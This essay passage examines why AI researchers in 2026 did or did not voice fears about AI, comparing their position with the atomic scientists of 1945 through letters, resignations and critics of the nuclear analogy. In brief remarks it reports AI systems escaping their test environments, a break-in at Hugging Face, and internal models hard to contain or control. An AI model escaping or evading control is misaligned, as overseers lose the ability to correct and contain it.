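Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days and 170 million in about ten. Leike's resignation in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about one million in its first 48 hours, although both were more senior than Coxon. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon attributed the difference to timing, because several AI systems had recently escaped their test environments. He had also given the *Wall Street Journal* the story before he posted.

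Lichtenberg points to the public's growing hostility to data centers, which had turned into majority opposition in February and March. He adds a less flattering explanation, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. This can happen whether the claim is true or false, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma. The explanation applies mostly to the public, because Hubinger and Marks had worked on the problem professionally and did not need a viral post to form an opinion.

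That autumn, some staff told CNN that they expected to lose their influence over the companies as AI learned to do their jobs. A researcher who believes this has another reason to speak, and less reason to wait for colleagues, because everyone's protest will be weaker later.

### Private fear and the people who said nothing

The replies to Coxon confirm that a number of researchers held the beliefs he described, but they are weaker evidence that those researchers had been hiding their beliefs. The chief executives had warned of extinction in 2023, and Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing a secret about what the industry's leaders thought. If executives were softening their views, they were probably doing so by giving lower probabilities and using calmer language.

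CNN's anonymous sources also suggest that researchers were fairly open with one another about their concerns. One who had recently left a company said that people often discussed the danger at Silicon Valley parties, and that a majority there would admit some chance of AI killing everyone. In that community, at least, there was little pluralistic ignorance about whether colleagues worried. A Google employee who does not go to such parties might have a very different impression.

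Anonymous signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are the clearest measure of a gap between private and public opinion. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 (24%) withheld their names. They agreed with the statement but would not say so publicly, even though some of the most powerful people in the industry had. They may have feared online harassment or trouble with a future employer more than they feared their managers. In 2024, nearly half the signers of the "right to warn" letter were anonymous. The drop suggests that speaking had become safer, but the earlier letter had very few signers and criticized the companies, so signing it took more courage.

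The survey that reporters usually cite, the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, cannot measure the gap between private and public opinion inside the companies. The research group AI Impacts conducted it before the release of ChatGPT and polled machine learning researchers in general. According to Nolan, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something as severe, and 10% when the question included losing control of advanced systems. The second figure is close to Hubinger's, so his estimate was not unusual among researchers, but it doesn't show how many people at Anthropic share it. Marks also published no figures for his claim about senior employees.

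About 96% of the staff in Trask's count had not signed the letter, but nobody can infer their opinions from that. Many may never have received an invitation to sign. Others may have found the text too weak or too strong, or thought the issue was not their concern. Someone on a work visa may have fully agreed with the letter and still decided not to sign.

Employees who disagreed with Coxon are hard to find in the coverage, partly because of how reporters chose whom to include. Zeteo set out to list experts who were sounding the alarm, which excluded researchers who thought the alarm was overdone. The closest to open dissent came from people who supported the July letter with reservations. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed it but promised followers who favor faster AI development to fight any permanent stop.

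On a related question, a group of 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter on July 24 urging the government not to restrict AI models that anyone can download. OpenAI later signed it too, but an individual engineer at one of these companies may have disagreed with it.

Skeptical employees could also have reasons to keep quiet. By September, someone at Anthropic who thought the risk of extinction was negligible would have had to contradict the chief executive, the head of alignment science and a very popular former colleague to say so publicly. Employees who said nothing may therefore have doubted the danger or feared it, and it is impossible to tell which was more common by counting worried posts.

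On November 24 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Outsiders cannot check such accounts against the models, and the accounts depend on which employees are willing to talk to a reporter. Those employees also take a greater risk than someone who posts a probability of extinction, because describing an unreleased model may disclose confidential information.

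## Where the comparison with AI researchers holds and where it fails

Some AI researchers compare their own work to the bomb. In comments on the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, like splitting the atom, could bring immense benefit and immense risk. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asks why people keep building something they think might destroy civilization, and suggests that the bomb may be the only precedent.

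The builders of two very different technologies can still be in a similar position, and it is their position that affects how ready they are to speak. The table lists seven ways in which AI researchers' position differs from that of project scientists in the autumn of 1945.

| | Atomic scientists, 1945 | AI researchers, 2026 | Expected effect on AI researchers' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | A weapon that had destroyed two cities | Some incidents and a forecast | Higher |
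| Technical facts | Agreed | Disputed | Higher |
| Penalty for speaking | Prison under secrecy law | Loss of a job, shares or reputation | Lower |
| Employers | One, in one country | Rival companies in several countries | Lower for criticism, higher for asking one's own company to stop |
| Employer's attitude | Hostile to public dissent | Some chief executives share the concern | Lower for mild statements |
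| The work | Finished | Still under way | Higher |
| The request | Defeat a bill | Create new powers | Lower for signing, higher for anything costly |

### A danger partly forecast

One difference between AI and the atomic bomb, according to Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024), is that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths." Someone who warns of a disaster that has not happened may look foolish, and so is likely to want more people to join them before speaking.

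The contrast is smaller than it looks, though. Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, but the scientists' main warnings, that the Soviet Union would soon have one and that no defense was possible, were still forecasts. AI researchers, meanwhile, can point to an actual event, the break-in at Hugging Face. Even proof may not convince everyone. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), notes that well past 1949, Truman seems to have doubted that the bomb had spread, although American aircraft had detected radioactive traces of the Soviet test.

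The record since 2023 suggests that a forecast is enough to make many people speak out, because hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement before anything like that break-in had happened. This agrees with the evidence from 1945, when the end of secrecy probably did more than the bomb's success to free scientists to speak.

Panda also thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment," because it may keep improving step by step. If he is right, colleagues' influence on one another should matter more than it did in August 1945. A sudden event can move everyone on the same day, whereas gradual evidence lowers thresholds a little at a time and gives people who speak early months to influence the rest. The replies to Jacob Coxon's resignation, several of which quoted him or one another, look more like this gradual spread than the founding of the site associations does.

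The dispute over AI's dangers is a harder problem for the comparison. Physicists in 1945 argued about policy but not about whether the bomb worked. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who chairs the *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board, called AI "a technology we do not understand" in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the idea that AI could destroy humanity is a story the industry itself has imposed.

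A researcher who cannot assess the danger alone has to rely partly on colleagues' judgment, as in an information cascade, so a long list of names may represent fewer independent opinions than it seems to. "Pacing the Frontier" also avoided the dispute over the risks. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that people could sign it without endorsing a particular view of the risks, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what they fear.

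### Penalties and rival employers

A project scientist who said too much could go to prison, while an AI researcher mostly risks losing a job or some shares, being sued, or having trouble with the next employer. These penalties are real but much milder, and since 2023 AI researchers have said things in public that no project scientist could have said in 1944.

The penalties for speaking out also vary more among AI researchers than they did among the atomic scientists. The Espionage Act applied to everyone on the bomb project, and the government relaxed its secrecy for everyone at once. An AI researcher's risk depends on savings, unvested shares and perhaps a visa. AI researchers do not all become free to speak on the same day, so a lifted ban cannot explain a sudden wave of AI warnings as it partly explains the wave of 1945. The closest equivalent came in May 2024, when OpenAI dropped its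 non-disparagement terms, but the "right to warn" letter that followed in June had only thirteen signers.

One close similarity is that both groups could publish their conclusions but had to hold back some of their best evidence. After the Smyth Report, atomic scientists could discuss the physics of fission but not the stockpile or the rate of production. An AI employee can post a probability of human extinction but usually cannot describe an unreleased model. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, likens military secrecy to the private ownership of scientific ideas, because both impede the free flow of knowledge.

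The Army controlled nearly all the bomb work in the United States, so a scientist who fell out with it had nowhere else to do that work. An AI researcher can move to a rival company, as Coxon did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, and this should make it easier to criticize an employer. But competition also makes it harder to ask that employer to stop. According to experts whom Nolan cites, no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

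An employee who wants a slowdown therefore needs to know what people at other companies would support. Employees could organize "We Will Not Be Divided" across companies much more easily than scientists could organize across the Army's sites. The companies themselves may find it harder to coordinate. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown.

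AI researchers have barely begun to organize across countries. At most 18 of the first 1,134 signers of "Pacing the Frontier" worked for a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, all American. The list therefore provides almost no evidence about the views of researchers at Chinese companies. The atomic scientists likewise could not speak for their Soviet colleagues.

### When the chief executive signs

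Groves tried to keep his scientists quiet, whereas Dario Amodei signed his employees' statement. Even Sam Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of AI acceleration, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development."

Executive endorsement makes speaking out less risky, and for the same reason it makes each signature weaker evidence of concern. By Kuran's reasoning, someone who signs against management's wishes must care enough to accept the damage to their reputation. If management approves, people with mild concerns can sign too, and so can people with no concerns who want to please their managers.

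Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that half of a company's employees are privately worried. If management is hostile to a letter, 10% of the worried employees and 0.5% of the others sign it, so the chance that a given signer is worried is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.005), or about 95%. If management endorses the letter, 30% of the worried employees and 10% of the others sign, and the chance falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. The second list is nearly four times as long, but each signature is weaker evidence that the signer is worried.

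Nobody knows how much this happened in July 2026. The later count Willison reported shows no rush to sign after OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the statement, but employees may have known what their managers thought of it before then.

When executives endorse employees' warnings, they also give outsiders a reason to discount them. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and military AI while executives get rich. An employee who signs the same text as an executive invites the same suspicion. The Chicago scientists did not have this problem in October 1945, because they were fighting a bill that three of the government's leading scientific advisers had publicly endorsed.

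The most informative statements of 2026 are therefore the ones that required the speaker to give something up or went further than executives had gone. Coxon's resignation did both, and Philbrick (2026) told readers of Slate that the warning came from "someone worth listening to." A speaker's willingness to give something up is good evidence of sincerity, but much weaker evidence that the speaker is right.

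### Unfinished work and an open-ended request

The scientists at Los Alamos organized after they had finished the bomb. While they were building it, they were too busy and absorbed to do much about politics, which suggests that we should expect AI researchers to be quiet now. In Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, the mathematician Y Cooper quotes Joseph Rotblat's recollection that "you just go on for the sake of producing a gadget." Cooper thinks this accurately describes AI research today.

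Yet AI researchers have signed letters and resigned while the work continues. The difference in the law is the most likely reason, though people also have a motive to speak while work is unfinished, because they can still hope to change the outcome. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that several scholars use the years from 1938 to 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, as their analogy for AI today. By that comparison, AI researchers are far more outspoken than the atomic scientists, who were writing secret memoranda at the same stage.

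In October 1945 the atomic scientists had a specific bill to criticize, May-Johnson, and a vote they could try to prevent. "Pacing the Frontier" set no deadline for its request. Such a mild request is easy to sign, but it gives nobody a reason to take leave from work and go to Washington right away. Google employees had a clearer target in 2018, when they objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to help drones with targeting and surveillance. Cooper recounts that they got the company to drop it.

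An employee could fear AI and still not want the Trump administration to have more control over it, because asking for new powers requires trusting whoever will hold them. According to Nolan, the administration had spent the two months before the statement restricting some advanced models and releasing others, with few rules. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks.

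The atomic scientists also asked for new powers. They got a civilian commission through a domestic bill with a sponsor and a text, but they did not get international control, which depended on agreement between rival countries. The request of July 2026 is closer to their request for international control.

### Writers for and against the analogy

Many writers who invoke the atomic scientists do so to tell AI developers how to behave. The Atlantic essay draws three lessons from the Met Lab: nobody can take back a discovery, society can still regulate its effects, and civilians should make the major decisions openly and democratically. Hansen also credits the scientists with helping to prevent nuclear weapons from being used in war again. The evidence doesn't support that much credit, because governments had other reasons for restraint.

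Unlike Hansen, Cooper prefers as models Rotblat, who left the bomb project, and the physicist Lise Meitner, who turned down an invitation to join it. Someone who would leave or refuse to join regardless of what others did has a threshold of zero, and the bomb project had very few such people. The movement that changed the law in 1946 consisted mostly of scientists who had stayed and built the bomb.

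Writers also disagree about how much power scientists had. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that those on the Manhattan Project felt powerless to limit the technology. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. Each view fits a different part of 1945. In June the scientists could not get a serious hearing for the Franck report. In October, when they could speak in public and had organizations behind them, they got a second day of hearings in Congress.

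The critics are mainly concerned with policy. Klyman and Piliero think that the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities. Bomb-making requires processes that have no peaceful use, while the AI system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a poison. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop it from spreading. Klyman and Piliero therefore want governments to agree on how to use AI instead of trying to restrict access to it.

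In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She points out that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and that the Secretary of Energy later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." But she finds the comparison useful for showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president who can launch nuclear weapons or the head of a company who can release a model. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is close to what the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" requested.

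The Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists founded, is also cautious about the analogy. In February 2026 it brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research, and summarized their view of the analogy as "informative and incomplete." Several of them said that talk of a new Manhattan Project obscures the fact that the government is not the main builder of AI and cannot control it through centralized secrecy.

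These are good objections to copying nuclear policy, and to treating AI as a race that a government project could win. They do less to weaken a comparison of the people involved. The ease of copying software, for example, has little to do with whether an engineer waits for colleagues before speaking out. Private ownership does matter, because it changes who can punish a critic and how.

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use the analogy and defends it. She argues that it can be useful even when the technologies differ a great deal, because it provides concepts, helps identify policies that would fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to imagine. In one of these studies, Toby Ord cites Soviet spying to argue that even wartime secrecy would not give an AI project much lead time to work on safety. But Hatz's defense makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because a nuclear policy counts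 as a lesson whether or not it would work for AI.

Matias (2026) uses the history more skeptically in *Strange Stability*, a discussion of the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name. In Wilson's account, the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became famous in the late 1960s for an article against a weapon that their first draft had supported, and both had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Matias concludes that people should ask who benefits from an expert's warning. That is a sensible question about AI companies, although a warning can be both profitable and true. But Bethe and Garwin were established advisers in the 1960s, whereas the movement of 1945 to 1947 was short of money for much of its existence.

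### Warnings that came after the bomb

One objection to using the atomic scientists as a model is that they warned the public only after they had built the bomb and the government had used it. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) concede most of this in *Once More Into the Breach*, writing that the physicists' wartime efforts to influence policy "were cloaked by secrecy, and all failed."

They reply that scientists shaped what came later. Linus Pauling, a chemist who had belonged to the Emergency Committee, led thousands of scientists in supporting the campaign against nuclear tests that helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Congress later listened to scientists who argued that Soviet missiles could overwhelm the proposed American defenses, and the two countries limited such defenses in 1972.

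The reply is fair, but these successes came 18 and 27 years after Hiroshima, and in both cases the public was already upset, first about fallout and then about nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs. The Atomic Energy Act is better evidence of what the 1945 movement could do, and there too the scientists needed powerful allies.

The reply works for AI only if people get a second chance. The bomb killed a great many people in two cities, but the rest of the world could still argue about what to do next. If Coxon is right about the danger of AI, there might be no one left to campaign after a catastrophe. Klyman and Piliero end by hoping that governments will regulate AI without first needing a catastrophe like Hiroshima.

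### Reasoning from one case

This single case can show with certainty only that worried experts don't always say so in public. Most voters in the Met Lab's July ballot wanted some kind of demonstration before full use of the bomb, and none of them told a newspaper. But a secrecy law was a large part of the reason, so silence at an AI company is not as likely to mean that its employees are worried.

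Estimating how often silence hides concern would take many more cases. Suppose someone starts by treating every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Learning of one silent group that was hiding serious concern raises their best estimate from 50% to 67%, but there is still a 90% probability that the true figure lies anywhere between about 22% and 97%. This calculation also assumes that the case was chosen at random, but people chose the Manhattan Project because it is famous.

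Hatz reports similar cautions from the scholars she reviews. Ord notes that history doesn't directly show what would have happened otherwise, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that the surviving record may be biased. Comparing Chicago with Los Alamos helps a little, because it provides two groups instead of one. The comparison makes it more plausible that a trusted leader at an AI company could persuade worried colleagues to wait, as Oppenheimer did. But both laboratories learned of Hiroshima on the same day, so comparing them cannot show what the scientists would have done if the bombing had not happened.

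The case also cannot show whether AI is dangerous. The atomic scientists were right that the American monopoly would be short, but that does not make a forecast about a different technology more likely to be true. People cite them as a model partly because they were right, and experts whose warnings proved wrong are easier to forget.

More than a thousand AI researchers and other employees had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" without a catastrophe, so 1945 does not show that experts need one before they will speak in large numbers.
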